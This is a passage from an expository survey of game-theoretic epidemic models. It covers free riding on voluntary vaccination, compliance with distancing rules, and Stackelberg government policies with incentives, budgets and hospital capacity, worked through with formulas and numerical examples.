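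This result depends on perfect isolation and a risk that never falls, conditions most epidemics do not meet. No one has yet proved uniqueness in general for diseases from which people recover. Schnyder and colleagues obtain a unique equilibrium under their own assumptions, but Olson and Reluga consider those assumptions convenient rather than realistic, particularly the ones about how to count costs and what people know about their own health.

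The disagreement about costs matters for policy because the cost function for caution determines when people act and how much caution they take. A government that knew exactly how much people feared the disease could still misjudge when they would act if it assumed the wrong cost function. With a quadratic cost, the first bit of caution adds almost no cost, so people take some at any prevalence. In Reluga's 2010 model, even the first bit has a significant cost, so people wait until the risk justifies it. In the 2026 model, each additional bit adds the same cost, so people take either as much caution as possible or none.

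### Why voluntary vaccination stops short

Vaccination creates a stronger temptation to rely on others. Suppose a disease circulates permanently and parents decide whether to vaccinate their newborns. At coverage $p$, in the standard SIR model with births and deaths, an unvaccinated person's lifetime chance of infection is

$$\pi(p) = 1 - \frac{1}{R_0(1-p)}.$$

This chance falls to zero at $p = 1 - 1/R_0$, the herd immunity threshold, where the disease can no longer sustain itself. Let $r$ be the perceived cost of vaccination, including the risk of side effects, divided by the cost of the disease. Parents vaccinate if $r$ is smaller than $\pi(p)$, so coverage settles where the two are equal:

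$$p^* = 1 - \frac{1}{R_0(1-r)}.$$

If $r$ is above zero, $p^*$ is below the coverage threshold that would stop the disease. As coverage approaches this threshold, the private benefit of vaccinating falls to zero, while the vaccine's risk stays the same. *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* explains that coverage beyond the threshold cannot be a Nash equilibrium if the vaccine carries any risk, because a small group could do better by not vaccinating.

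Bauch and Earn (2004) used this kind of analysis to study vaccine scares and concluded that a rise in perceived risk tends to reduce uptake more for more contagious diseases, such as measles and whooping cough. With $r = 0.1$, the formula gives an equilibrium coverage of 72% if $R_0 = 4$ and 93% if $R_0 = 15$. In the extreme case where parents come to believe the vaccine is worse than the disease, coverage drops to zero for both, so it falls further for the more contagious disease. Bauch and Earn also found that the old coverage is hard to restore after a scare, even if perceived risk falls a long way.

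How far voluntary coverage falls short of the herd immunity threshold depends on $r$. At $R_0 = 4$ the threshold is 75%. Coverage reaches only 50% if the vaccine seems half as bad as the disease, but if it seems a thousandth as bad, coverage falls short by only 0.025 percentage points. *Ebola could be eradicated through voluntary vaccination* (Brettin, Rossi–Goldthorpe and colleagues, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion for Ebola, which kills a large share of its victims. In the paper's model, self-interested people bring coverage almost to the herd immunity threshold, and the paper suggests that voluntary vaccination combined with public education could eradicate the disease.

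These calculations treat vaccination as a purely private decision about risk. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a review, finds evidence that people free-ride, but also that trust, social norms and misinformation affect their decisions. If parents vaccinate their children partly because other parents do, higher coverage can make vaccination more attractive instead of less.

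### People who ignore official advice

The models described so far treat everyone as alike. In *Incorporating Authority Perception, Economic Status, and Behavioral Response in Infectious Disease Control*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) divide the population into six groups, based on three income levels and whether people want to follow official recommendations. They based the groups and some of the model's parameters on an online survey in Illinois, run in two waves between November 2024 and March 2025. About 52% of the modelled population is indifferent to official advice.

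Everyone chooses how much to socialise, on a scale where 1 is normal life, and how much effort to put into getting vaccinated. People who want to follow the advice dislike departing from the guideline, and indifferent people dislike departing from their usual social life. Their behaviour resembles the formula for $\kappa$ above. Susceptible followers reduce their socialising from the guideline level, and indifferent people reduce theirs from 1, by an amount that grows with their risk.

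Liu and colleagues compared three guidelines:

| Guideline | Level for susceptible and recovered people | Level for infected people | Fall in peak prevalence, by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 0.9 | 0.9 | (baseline) |
| Targeted at the infected | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4.1 to 5.0 points |
| Strict | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.9 to 9.4 points |

Under the strict guideline, indifferent people take advantage of the followers' caution. At their most careful, they socialise more than under the permissive guideline, by 0.034 in the low-income group and 0.025 in the high-income group. This crowding out weakens the policy, but the increases are small compared with the recommended cut of 0.3 for followers, and infections still fall in every group.

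All groups vaccinate less under the strict guideline. Followers cut back so much that they vaccinate less than indifferent people, because their own distancing and everyone else's already protects them. Tightening guidelines during a vaccination campaign may therefore undermine the campaign. The targeted guideline reduces vaccination less. It also narrows the largest gap in prevalence, between low-income indifferent people and high-income followers, from 3.9 points to 2.8, while the strict guideline leaves that gap unchanged.

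Lowering everyone's vaccination cost to the level high-income followers already face reduces the peak by only 0.4 to 0.9 points. High-income followers then vaccinate slightly less because other people vaccinate more.

To test how much attitudes matter, Liu and colleagues also replaced the indifferent people with followers. Under the permissive guideline, this lowered peak prevalence by 2.0 to 2.3 percentage points compared with the mixed population. A government that wrongly assumed everyone wanted to follow its advice would underestimate the peak by about that much. Liu and colleagues call attitudes to authority a dominant factor, although in their results the strict guideline lowers the peak three to four times as much. But their test may understate the effect of attitudes, since the permissive guideline requires so little that followers and indifferent people behave almost alike. The survey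 informs only the model's inputs, so the responses to the three guidelines are calculated rather than observed.

### When the leader expects the wrong response

The small game illustrates how much such errors can worsen the outcome. The leader expects people to take caution equal to average exposure, $a_i = X$, and sets the restriction at $3/11$. People might instead take half or twice as much caution at any given exposure.

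| People's caution | Best restriction | Cost at the best restriction | Cost if the leader sets 3/11 | Cost in simultaneous play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X/2$ | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.339 | 0.340 |
| $X$ (as expected) | 3/11 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.278 |
| $2X$ | 1/4 | 0.250 | 0.251 | 0.250 |

If people are half as careful as expected, the leader loses slightly more from the error than it would have gained by moving first with a correct forecast. If they are twice as careful, the leader does slightly worse than a government that adjusts to what people do. Both losses are small because behaviour changes smoothly with the restriction, so a small error in the policy changes its effect only slightly.

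Compliance with a legal limit may not change smoothly. *Effectiveness of Social Distancing under Partial Compliance of Individuals* (Shin and Lee, 2024) models a government that caps social activity, where anyone who exceeds the cap faces an expected penalty $c$. People weigh the penalty against the pleasure of social life and the risk of infection. The simplest case is a recovered person, who has no infection risk to consider. Her pleasure from activity $x$ is $\ln x - x + 1$, which is zero in normal life ($x = 1$) and negative below it. She obeys a cap of one half if $c$ exceeds 0.19, and a cap of one quarter if $c$ exceeds 0.64.

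A person facing an expected penalty of 0.3 obeys a cap of 0.42, but if the government tightens the cap to 0.40, she ignores it and returns to normal life. Shin and Lee conclude that very strict rules can backfire unless the penalties are substantial. A leader who wants the strictest rule that people will obey has to set it close to the point where compliance collapses, so a small error in estimating the penalty people expect can make the whole policy fail.

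The cap has no effect on susceptible people who would be cautious enough to stay below it anyway. If the cap is tighter than the level they would choose themselves and the penalty is small, they ignore it and keep to that level. When the penalty is larger, breaking the rule can become safer as more people obey it, so an equilibrium can have some people obeying and others not.

Shin and Lee suggest exempting immune people from the rules when reinfection is rare, which could reduce both infections and social costs. In their model an infected person has a certain number of encounters, and immune people who go out take up some of them.

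People may also lack the foresight that mean-field models give them. *Analysis of a Competitive Bivirus SIS Epidemic Model* (2026), which studies two viruses competing for the same population, assumes that people know how many others are infected but not their own true risk. They switch between distancing and normal life according to which seems better at the moment. If $z$ is the share of susceptible people who distance, a standard equation for this kind of switching is

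$$\frac{dz}{dt} = z(1-z)\,\big(\text{perceived payoff of distancing} - \text{perceived payoff of normal life}\big).$$

Biologists call this a replicator equation and use it to describe how a successful trait spreads. For the same difference in payoff, distancing spreads about 25 times faster when half the people already do it than when 1% do. A population that follows this equation can therefore be slow to react to a new outbreak, even when the danger is obvious.

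When no change has been announced, a government may find it hard to tell whether people plan ahead or respond only to current conditions. In the exact solution of Schnyder and colleagues, people with perfect foresight distance in proportion to current prevalence, and people who follow a simple rule of thumb could do exactly the same. But if the government announces that a vaccine will arrive in two months, or that it will close bars next month, people who plan ahead change their behaviour at once. People who respond only to current conditions wait until the vaccine arrives or the bars close, however firmly the government has committed itself.

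## How the government's best policy is computed

A government that wants to lead has to find the policy whose population equilibrium suits it best. Solving the population's game for every possible policy and comparing the results can take too much computation. If the government sets four measures every week for ten weeks, with five possible levels for each, there are $5^{40}$ policies, about $9 \times 10^{27}$, and each requires solving the forward and backward equations again. Aurell and colleagues reject this approach for their model because it would take too much computation. They and others instead solve for the policy and the population's response together.

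### Guidelines, vaccination and a budget

In Liu and Dayanıklı's model, the government announces a guideline for each health state: $\lambda_S$ for susceptible people, $\lambda_I$ for infected people and $\lambda_R$ for recovered people. A guideline of 1 means normal social life and 0 means complete isolation. The government also vaccinates susceptible people at a rate $v$. People choose only how much to socialise, not whether to get vaccinated.

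Someone who socialises at level $x$ under a guideline $\lambda$ bears a cost of $(\lambda - x)^2$ per day, plus a further cost $c$ for each day she is infected. A susceptible person catches the disease at rate $\beta x \lambda_I i$, where $i$ is prevalence and $\lambda_I$ is how much infected people socialise. Write $V_S$ and $V_I$ for the future costs that a susceptible and an infected person can expect. She then picks the $x$ that minimises

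$$(\lambda_S - x)^2 + \beta x \lambda_I i\,(V_I - V_S),$$

which gives

$$x_S = \lambda_S - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta \lambda_I i\,(V_I - V_S).$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.5$, 20% of people are infected, and the infected socialise at a level of 0.6. If infection would raise a susceptible person's expected costs by 5, she sets her own level of socialising 0.15 below her guideline.

Infected people follow their guideline exactly. They recover at the same rate whatever they do, so their socialising affects only the cost of departing from the guideline, which is zero if they follow it. The same applies to recovered people.

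This makes the public very easy to govern. Nobody socialises more than the guideline allows, unlike the indifferent people in the Illinois model or the rule-breakers in Shin and Lee's. A strict guideline doesn't bother anyone, because people measure their loss from the guideline, not from normal life. If the government told infected people to isolate completely, they would do so without any loss.

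The costs of strictness fall on the government. With $s$ and $r$ for the susceptible and recovered shares, its budget $B$ changes according to

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -m_S(1-\lambda_S)s - m_I(1-\lambda_I)i - m_R(1-\lambda_R)r - m_v v s,$$

where the $m$'s are prices. The government minimises

$$\int_0^T \Big[K_i i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_h K_h(\lambda_h - \bar\lambda_h)^2 + \tfrac12 K_v(v-\bar v)^2\Big]dt \;+\; K_B \min(0, B_T)^2.$$

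The barred values are the levels that public health experts recommend, and the sum runs over the three health states $h$. Liu and Dayanıklı interpret the penalty for departing from the recommended levels as damage to the reputation of the government, which people may find too lenient or too strict. The last term penalises a deficit at the end but doesn't forbid one. The formula leaves out the costs that people bear.

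### The population as a constraint

The government can't choose $x_S$ directly, so Liu and Dayanıklı add the population's equilibrium conditions to its problem as constraints. They adapted this approach from *The Maximum Principle for Global Solutions of Stochastic Stackelberg Differential Games* (Bensoussan, Chen and Sethi, 2012), which treats a leader with a single follower. The government then has to keep track of seven quantities: the three population shares, the expected future cost in each of the three health states, and the budget.

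The shares and the budget have known starting values, but the expected costs are known only at the end, when they are zero because the model stops there. The government can therefore influence these costs at every earlier date, including the first.

Each of the seven quantities has an adjoint variable, which measures how a small change in that quantity affects the government's cost. The adjoint variables for the shares, $\varphi_S$, $\varphi_I$ and $\varphi_R$, measure how much the government's remaining cost would rise if slightly more people were in that state. The difference $\varphi_I - \varphi_S$ is therefore how much one more infection adds to the government's cost. The adjoint variable for the budget, $\chi$, is zero if the government ends with money left over and negative if it ends in deficit, because extra money would then reduce its cost.

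People's caution before time $t$ depends partly on what they expect after $t$. The adjoint variables for expected costs, $\psi$, measure how much this dependence matters to the government at time $t$. They are zero at the start, when nobody has yet acted on any expectation. Afterwards $\psi_S$ turns negative, as long as infections raise the government's costs.

The condition for the best vaccination rate shows how the prices work together. If immunity lasts, it follows from their equations that

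$$v = \bar v + \frac{1}{K_v}\Big[s(\varphi_S - \varphi_R) - \psi_S V_S + \chi m_v s\Big].$$

The government starts from the recommended rate. It vaccinates more if moving people from susceptible to immune is valuable, and less if money is short. The middle term is positive and also raises the rate, because people who expect to be vaccinated soon have more reason to stay healthy until then. For example, expecting vaccination in week six makes them more careful in week three.

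This middle term is the dynamic version of the leader's extra term in the small game. A government that takes behaviour as given has no $\psi$. A government that recalculated its plan in week six would reset $\psi$ to 0, because people's caution in week three would already be in the past. It would then generally choose a different path from the one it had announced.

### Solving by repeated guesses

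The policy, people's caution, the adjoint variables and the course of the epidemic all depend on one another, so Liu and Dayanıklı start with a guess for every path and then repeat these steps:

1. Work out how much susceptible people socialise, using the response formula.
2. Run the epidemic forward from its known start.
3. Run people's expected costs backward from zero at the end.
4. Run the budget forward and use the final balance to set $\chi$.
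5. Run $\varphi$ backward from the end and $\psi$ forward from the start.
6. Put the new values into the optimality conditions to get a new policy.

The computation stops when no path changes by more than 0.001 between rounds. The first three steps resemble the method for finding a population equilibrium under a given policy, except that the policy also changes in every round. The government therefore never has to solve the population's game completely for a policy it will later reject.

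### A 70-day epidemic

In the experiment, the epidemic lasts 70 days and starts with 5% of the population infected. The transmission rate is 0.5 and the recovery rate 0.08, so $R_0$ is about 6. Each day of infection lowers a person's payoff by 1. The government starts with a budget of 1.

Liu and Dayanıklı compare the Stackelberg policy with two fixed policies. One has almost no regulation, with all guidelines at 0.95 and no vaccination. The other is light regulation, which uses the experts' recommended values: 0.8 for susceptible people, 0.6 for infected people, 0.95 for recovered people, and a vaccination rate of 0.02 per day.

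The Stackelberg policy leads to visibly fewer infections than either of them. Compared with light regulation, it spends a larger share on vaccination and generally less on distancing. It uses up the budget faster at first but ends with a much smaller deficit. Vaccination starts high and eventually drops below the recommended rate. The guideline for susceptible people starts more lenient than the experts advise, partly because nearly everyone is susceptible at first and restricting them all is expensive. It then gradually approaches 0.8.

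Liu and Dayanıklı conclude that governments should act early to prevent infections, but in this experiment the reason is largely financial. The weight on infections, $K_i$, is only 0.001, so even if the whole population were infected for all 70 days, the infection term would add 0.07 to the government's cost, while a deficit as large as the initial budget adds 1. Infected people are also the most expensive to restrict. Holding an infected person to the recommended level costs four times as much per day as holding a susceptible person to it. Even with a deficit of only 0.1, each day a person is infected adds at least eight times as much to the government's cost through the budget as through the infection term. A government that cared more about health, or had cheaper ways to isolate people, might divide its spending differently.

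Liu and Dayanıklı prove that their equations have exactly one solution if the horizon is short enough. With the experiment's parameters, their proof covers only horizons of less than a day, whereas the simulation runs for 70 days. Such bounds are usually far too cautious, and the algorithm did converge over the 70 days, but no theorem rules out a second solution. For longer horizons, they suggest dividing the period into short pieces and solving these from last to first. This works only if the solution for each piece varies smoothly enough with the state of the epidemic at its start.

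The algorithm may also compute a policy outside the permitted range when the initial budget is very small or vaccination is very expensive. Liu and Dayanıklı chose parameters that avoid this problem, but a budget constraint matters most in a poor country with costly vaccines.

The experiment also doesn't measure the value of moving first, because both comparison policies are fixed. A simultaneous game, in which the government takes people's socialising as given, would give a third policy. Guidelines in this model affect infections only by changing what people do, so the government would see no health benefit in them. It would set them at the recommended levels, or more leniently to save money, but it would still adjust vaccination to the epidemic. Its distancing policy might therefore look much like light regulation. It is unknown how much of the improvement comes from moving first and how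 much from a better vaccination schedule.

### Paying people to take part

The government in Aurell and colleagues' model has guidelines too, but it cannot vaccinate. Instead it pays each person at the end, and the amount can depend on her health over the whole period. Aurell and colleagues assume that the population rejects any scheme that would leave the typical person with an expected cost above some threshold, so the government considers only schemes that people will accept. Economists call this requirement a participation constraint. People who accept the scheme agree to the penalties for departing from the guidelines, but they don't have to follow every guideline.

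Let $D$ be a person's expected cost before the payment, $P$ the average payment and $M$ the highest cost she will accept. Let $G$ be the government's other costs. People accept if $D - P \le M$, so the cheapest acceptable payment is $P = D - M$, and the government's total cost becomes

$$G + P = G + D - M.$$

The government therefore counts people's costs in full, even though they don't appear in its own objective. If a stricter guideline saved the government 1 but cost people 1.5, the government would have to pay them 1.5 more, so it would not tighten the guideline. The government in Liu and Dayanıklı's model doesn't have to compensate people, so it lacks this reason not to tighten the guideline.

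The threshold $M$ determines how much the government pays but not which guidelines it chooses. This follows from assuming that a unit of money is worth as much to the people who receive it as to the government. In the experiment $M$ is zero, so the payment has to make up for all the losses people expect, including those from illness.

The government can also use the payment to change behaviour. If it pays people more for staying healthy, they lose more by getting infected, so they are more careful. Aurell and colleagues show that a suitable payment can bring about any level of caution among susceptible people, so the government can treat their caution as its own choice. The result is close to the planner's optimum. How much infected people socialise doesn't affect their own health, so the payment can't influence them in this way, and the government can reach them only through their guideline.

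In the small game, by contrast, moving first closed only 2/11 of the gap to the planner's optimum. The leader in that game could impose only a single blunt restriction, while the leader here can reward each person according to her health, which requires knowing who fell ill and when.

### Training a neural network to find the policy

The payment also makes the problem easier to compute. Aurell and colleagues use Sannikov's trick, named after the economist Yuliy Sannikov, to compute people's expected costs forward in time instead of backward.

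The method works like keeping an account for each person. The government chooses the opening balance, which is the total cost she can expect under the scheme, and deducts her costs as she bears them. It also chooses how much the balance changes if she falls ill, which determines how careful she is. At the end, the government settles the remaining balance with the final payment. Since it can set this payment to match any balance, her expectations are always correct, and no backward equation is left to solve.

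This leaves an ordinary optimisation problem with three unknown functions: the guidelines over time, the opening balances, and the changes in the balance when someone's health changes. A neural network, which is a flexible formula with many adjustable numbers, represents each function. The computer simulates a population of individuals who fall ill and recover at random, adds up the government's cost, and adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have lowered that cost. It repeats this hundreds of times, simulating a new population each time.

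Aurell and colleagues tested the method on an SIR model for which they could derive a nearly exact solution. The network came very close to the lowest possible cost, and its epidemic looked much like the exact one. But its guidelines matched the exact ones only on average, not in how they changed over time. Evidently, many different schedules give the government about the same cost. A network's schedule may therefore be nearly optimal in cost and still be a poor guide to when to tighten the rules.

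The method depends on a final payment that many governments couldn't make. Dayanıklı and Laurière (2023) remove this requirement in *A Machine Learning Method for Stackelberg Mean Field Games*. They also run expected costs forward, but the final balance must equal a value that the model prescribes, such as zero, and they add a penalty to the government's cost for any mismatch. When the penalty is small, the computed behaviour may not be quite an equilibrium, but they prove that the solution approaches the true one as the penalty grows. Their examples come from contract theory and financial risk, not epidemics.

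### Early lockdowns and cautious people

Before solving the government's problem, Aurell and colleagues simulated several fixed policies over 50 days, with $R_0 = 2.5$ and 10% of people infected at the start. Their finding about early lockdowns comes from these simulations.

| Case | Guideline for susceptible people | Guideline for infected people |
|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 1 | 1 |
| Early lockdown | 0.7 for the first 10 days, then 1 | 0.6 for the first 10 days, then 0.9 |
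| Late lockdown | 1 until day 40, then 0.7 | 0.9 until day 40, then 0.6 |

The early lockdown resulted in the fewest infections and no lockdown in the most, but the comparison is biased towards the early lockdown. Without it, infections peak around day 15, so a lockdown on day 40 starts after most infections have occurred. The late lockdown also has a stricter guideline for infected people from the first day, which probably accounts for most of its advantage over no lockdown.

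The early lockdown doesn't end the epidemic either. While it lasts, each case leads to roughly 0.95 others, so prevalence falls slowly. Once it ends, that number rises to about 1.8, and infections peak around day 28. A government could use the extra two weeks to prepare hospitals, but the model includes neither hospitals nor vaccines, so the delay alone has no value in it.

Aurell and colleagues then solved the full Stackelberg problem for a larger model with an incubation period and deaths. Susceptible people who didn't feel safe enough following the government's advice socialised less than it recommended. Aurell and colleagues conclude that a government shouldn't assume strict obedience when it designs its policy.

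In this simulation, infected people recover at a rate of 10% a day and die at a rate of 1% a day, so about one in eleven dies, and death carries a very large penalty in the model. In the simpler model without deaths, people stayed close to the guidelines. The simulation shows that fear can make people want to be more careful than the government advises, but it can't show how often this happens in real epidemics.

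### Policies that react to the epidemic

In both models the government fixes its guidelines in advance, which is risky if it has misjudged the situation. Under the recommended guidelines in Liu and Dayanıklı's experiment, cases at first double about every five days, leaving aside the effect of people's extra caution. If twice as many people were infected at the start as the government believed, the epidemic would run about five days ahead of the plan, and the government would not adjust its guidelines in response.

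Vasal and Berry compute a policy that depends on the current state of the epidemic. In their vaccine example, people are either healthy or infected, and in each period they decide whether to pay for a vaccine that leaves them healthy in the next period. Infected people who don't pay stay infected. Healthy people who don't pay catch the disease with a probability of 0.9 times the prevalence. Each period of infection costs 0.2, and people count next period's costs at 90% of this period's. The government sets the vaccine's price, weighing public welfare against the cost of the subsidy.

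Vasal and Berry begin with the last period. For every possible prevalence, they find the population's response to each price and pick the price that is best for the government. They then move back one period and do the same, using the values they have just calculated to represent the future. This produces a table that gives a price for every prevalence, so if cases rise unexpectedly, the government can look up the price for the new prevalence.

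According to Vasal and Berry, the work of solving for all periods at once grows double exponentially with the number of periods, while with their method it grows only in proportion to that number. But the table can become huge. If the government measures each share of the population in steps of one percentage point, a model with two health states needs 101 rows. An SIR model needs 5,151, and the five-state model of Aurell and colleagues would need about 4.6 million. A policy fixed in advance avoids this problem because the government only has to calculate the one course of the epidemic it expects.

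In the example, everybody ends up healthy. Vasal and Berry don't report what would have happened without a subsidy, but judging by their numbers, a small one could make a big difference. Suppose the full price is 0.2, everyone is infected and nobody buys the vaccine. A person who gets it will probably be infected again soon, so it is worth slightly less than 0.198 to her, and she doesn't buy it. If everyone else bought it, the disease would disappear and she would buy it too. Both outcomes are population equilibria, and a subsidy of just over 1% of the price is enough to rule out the one where everyone is infected.

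A less obvious drawback of working backward is that it gives up part of the leader's power. Vasal and Berry take later prices as settled when they calculate this period's price, so the government can't choose a later price for its effect on what people do now. Bensoussan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of solution, which differ in this respect and in whether the policy responds to news.

| Solution | What the government commits to | Responds to news? | How to compute it |
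|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | A path for the whole period | No | Forward and backward equations together |
| Closed-loop | A rule for the whole period | Yes | Forward and backward equations together |
| Feedback | Its policy for the current period | Yes | One period at a time, starting with the last |

Liu and Dayanıklı's policy is open-loop. Vasal and Berry have the leader commit to a policy for the whole game, but they require it to be the leader's best choice from every date onwards, which makes it a feedback solution. Bensoussan and colleagues note that a feedback leader has an advantage over the follower only within each stage. *Deterministic Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (2022) calls a feedback solution local, and calls a solution global if the leader announces it for the whole horizon before the game starts.

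Simply working backward does not give the global solution. That method relies on Bellman's principle that the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal from any later date. *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) explains that the principle fails for both open-loop and closed-loop leaders, and credits Simaan and Cruz with noticing the problem in 1973. The best price for June depends partly on how people act in May because they expect that price. If the government works out the June price first, in isolation, it leaves out that effect.

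The difference could be considerable for vaccine subsidies. A government that can commit for the whole period might announce that the subsidy will end in June, so that people get vaccinated in May. A feedback leader, like the ministry that sets its rules again every Monday, can't make such an announcement credible.

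## What incentives can achieve and what they cost

In the small game, a leader that can only restrict contacts closes 2/11 of the gap between simultaneous play and the planner's optimum. A subsidy for caution can close the whole gap.

Let the government pay each person $s$ per unit of caution and cover the bill with an equal tax on everyone. One person's caution makes no noticeable difference to her tax, so she adds caution until its cost equals what it saves her plus the subsidy. This gives

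$$A = X + s, \qquad X = \frac{1-g-s}{2}.$$

If the government sets $s = 1/4$ and $g = 1/4$, people take caution of $1/2$, exposure falls to $1/4$ and the total cost is 0.250, which is the planner's optimum. The subsidy equals $X$, the benefit that one more unit of caution brings to other people. Economists call such taxes and subsidies Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed them. On average, each person receives $1/8$ in subsidy and pays $1/8$ in tax. The scheme still changes behaviour because a person's subsidy depends on her own caution and her tax doesn't.

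In a simultaneous game, the government takes people's caution as given, so it sees the subsidy as only a transfer from taxpayers to the same taxpayers and has no reason to offer it. If running the scheme costs anything, the government sets $s = 0$, and restriction, caution and exposure are again all $1/3$. (If the scheme cost nothing, the government would be indifferent to $s$, and the planner's optimum would be one of many simultaneous equilibria.) A subsidy lowers infections only through people's response, whereas a restriction also lowers them directly. An incentive policy therefore needs a government that moves first and that people trust to pay.

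The leader's task is easy in the small game because the government can see how careful each person is, can transfer money without loss, and has one instrument for each thing it wants to control. Epidemic models show what happens when these conditions fail.

### Steering a whole epidemic

Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2022), in *Rational social distancing policy during epidemics with limited healthcare capacity*, build a model with three levels. The bottom level is an SIR epidemic. At the middle level, people choose how much to distance, given the epidemic and the government's incentives. At the top level, the government chooses an incentive $\varepsilon(t)$ for every moment, knowing how people will respond.

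The population behaves as in the exact solution described earlier, where everyone bears the cost of distancing. If $\varepsilon$ is negative, the government rewards people for each unit by which they lower their transmission rate below normal. If it is positive, the government rewards activity. The government shares out any surplus or deficit equally. Write $D$ for how much worse off an infection would leave a person. The population equilibrium is then

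$$k = R_0 - \tfrac12 D\,s\,i + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon.$$

The government has its own estimate of the damage from one more infection, $D_g$, which includes the further infections it leads to. If incentives cost the government nothing, and it weighs the cost of distancing as people do, its best choice is

$$\varepsilon = (D - D_g)\,s\,i, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad k = R_0 - \tfrac12 D_g\,s\,i.$$

Under the government's incentive, $k$ does not depend on people's own valuation $D$. Suppose $R_0 = 4$, 60% of people are susceptible and 2% are infected. A person who puts the damage from an infection at 200 chooses $k = 2.8$ on her own. A government that puts it at 300 wants $k = 2.2$ and gets it by setting $\varepsilon = -1.2$. If people cared less about the disease, the government would need a larger incentive, but the epidemic would run the same course.

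When the government and the public have the same goals, free incentives produce the planner's optimum. When their goals differ, the incentives produce the government's optimum, which may be far from what people would choose for themselves even if they could coordinate perfectly.

The main example uses the same numbers as the exact solution, $R_0 = 4$ and an infection cost of 400, so 82% of people eventually catch the disease if the government does nothing. The total can't stay below the herd immunity threshold of 75% because no vaccine comes in time. Free incentives bring the total closer to this threshold and shorten the epidemic.

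The government first encourages people to go out and only later encourages them to distance. Each person hopes to escape the disease, so she is careful early on. But enough people have to be infected before the epidemic can end, and early caution mostly delays this. The government can prevent only the excess infections, those that occur after the population has reached herd immunity. Schnyder and colleagues compare this policy to Japan's "Go To" campaign, which subsidised domestic tourism from July 2020 before the government turned to social distancing. However, that campaign was meant to revive tourism, and a government that expected a vaccine within a year would have had good reason to keep infections down from the start.

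Incentives also have costs, because taxes distort markets and someone has to run the scheme and check who qualifies. Schnyder and colleagues also consider a government that loses 0.5 for every unit it pays out. This government begins encouraging distancing earlier, so that it never has to encourage very strong distancing, though it doesn't necessarily intervene less. The peak is lower than when incentives cost nothing, but more people are infected in total.

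A full leader might do somewhat better than this costly policy. The conditions that Schnyder and colleagues derive treat $D$ as given at each moment, so they have no counterpart to $\psi$, the variables that measure the value of shaping expectations in Liu and Dayanıklı's model. This omission doesn't matter when incentives are free, because the government can offset any change in $D$. When incentives are costly, the government could save money by announcing future measures that make people more careful now.

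### When hospitals can fill up

An infection is more dangerous when hospitals are full. To represent this, Schnyder and colleagues let the cost of an infection rise from $\alpha_0$ to $\alpha_1$ as prevalence passes a threshold $i_{hc}$:

$$\alpha(i) = \alpha_0 + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_0}{2}\Big(\tanh\big[300\,(i - i_{hc})\big] + 1\Big).$$

They set $\alpha_0 = 100$ and, for the government's problem, $i_{hc} = 0.01$. With $\alpha_1 = 400$, an infection costs about 114 at a prevalence of 0.5%, 250 at 1% and 386 at 1.5%.

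Without a government, people lower the peak gradually as $\alpha_1$ rises. When the threshold is 10%, the peak falls to about that level once $\alpha_1$ is two to three times $\alpha_0$, and stays close to it as $\alpha_1$ rises further. People keep prevalence there because going slightly over would make every infection much worse for them.

When a government sets incentives, the outcome changes abruptly at a critical value of $\alpha_1$. Up to that value, the best policy allows a high peak and overfull hospitals. Just above it, the best policy holds infections near the threshold, with a lower peak than people would reach by themselves. The critical value depends on how much incentives cost. If they are free, it is markedly smaller than the $\alpha_1$ at which people on their own would bring the peak down to the threshold.

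The jump occurs because the government's problem has two local optima, one with less distancing and many infections at once, and the other with enough distancing to protect the hospitals. As $\alpha_1$ rises, the first gets worse faster than the second, and at the critical value they are equally good. Intermediate policies are worse than both because they require a lot of distancing and still overfill the hospitals.

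Schnyder and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 may have been close to this switch, which might help explain why governments responded so differently. They support this with only a rough calculation and decline to assign values, and governments also differed in many other ways. In their model, though, two governments could agree almost completely about the costs and still choose opposite policies. Close to the switch, the two policies are about equally good by the government's own measure, although they lead to very different numbers of people infected at the peak. Choosing the wrong policy makes the outcome much worse by that measure only when the government has badly misjudged the cost of an infection.

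Costly incentives lose much of their advantage when full hospitals are very dangerous, because people are then frightened enough to protect the hospitals without being paid. When $\alpha_1$ is low, a government that loses 0.5 per unit paid out still achieves a lower total cost than no intervention. When $\alpha_1$ is high, the totals are roughly equal because the government spends on incentives what it saves on infections. Adding hospital capacity helps more reliably in this model, since the total cost of the epidemic falls strongly as the capacity threshold rises. Intensive care capacity differed widely between countries in April 2020, with about 5 beds per 100,000 people in Japan, 7 in the United Kingdom and 34 in Germany.

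### Acting before people are afraid

If people become careful as prevalence rises, they need the least encouragement at the peak. *No Panic in Pandemic* studies the timing of lockdowns and distancing rules in a repeated Stackelberg game with an SIR epidemic. People in this model follow a multinomial logit rule, under which an option's probability rises with its payoff, but they don't always pick the best one. In the standard version with two options, a person stays at home 73% of the time if doing so is better by one unit of payoff, and 95% of the time if it is better by three.

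A population that follows a logit rule responds smoothly to policy, unlike the one in Shin and Lee's model, where compliance can collapse. Each time the policy is tightened, a few more people comply or a few stop complying, so setting the penalty slightly wrong does little harm.

*No Panic in Pandemic* finds that people are more active in equilibrium than is best for society, because they ignore the risk they pose to others. Measures at moderate prevalence can therefore matter at least as much as measures at the peak. Numerical studies based on COVID-19 data from Minnesota support this, and the result is consistent with the other models. At moderate prevalence, people still see little danger to themselves, but each infection they avoid can prevent a long chain of others. At the peak, fear already keeps many people at home, and immunity will soon shorten the chains of infection anyway.

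### Behaviour the government cannot see

Governments rarely know how many people someone met last week. This creates what economists call moral hazard, where one party pays for effort it can't observe. *Incentives, lockdown, and testing* (Hubert, Mastrolia and colleagues, 2022) studies a government that sees only how many people are susceptible and infected. Random shocks affect transmission, so a fall in cases may result from caution or luck.

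The government announces a tax that people pay at the end of a 200-day lockdown period. The amount depends on how infections develop. The government may also pay for testing. The tax is compulsory, but the government promises not to leave people worse off than they would be in an epidemic where nobody did anything. At the start, about 0.01% of people are infected, the normal transmission rate is 0.2 per day, and $R_0$ is about 2.

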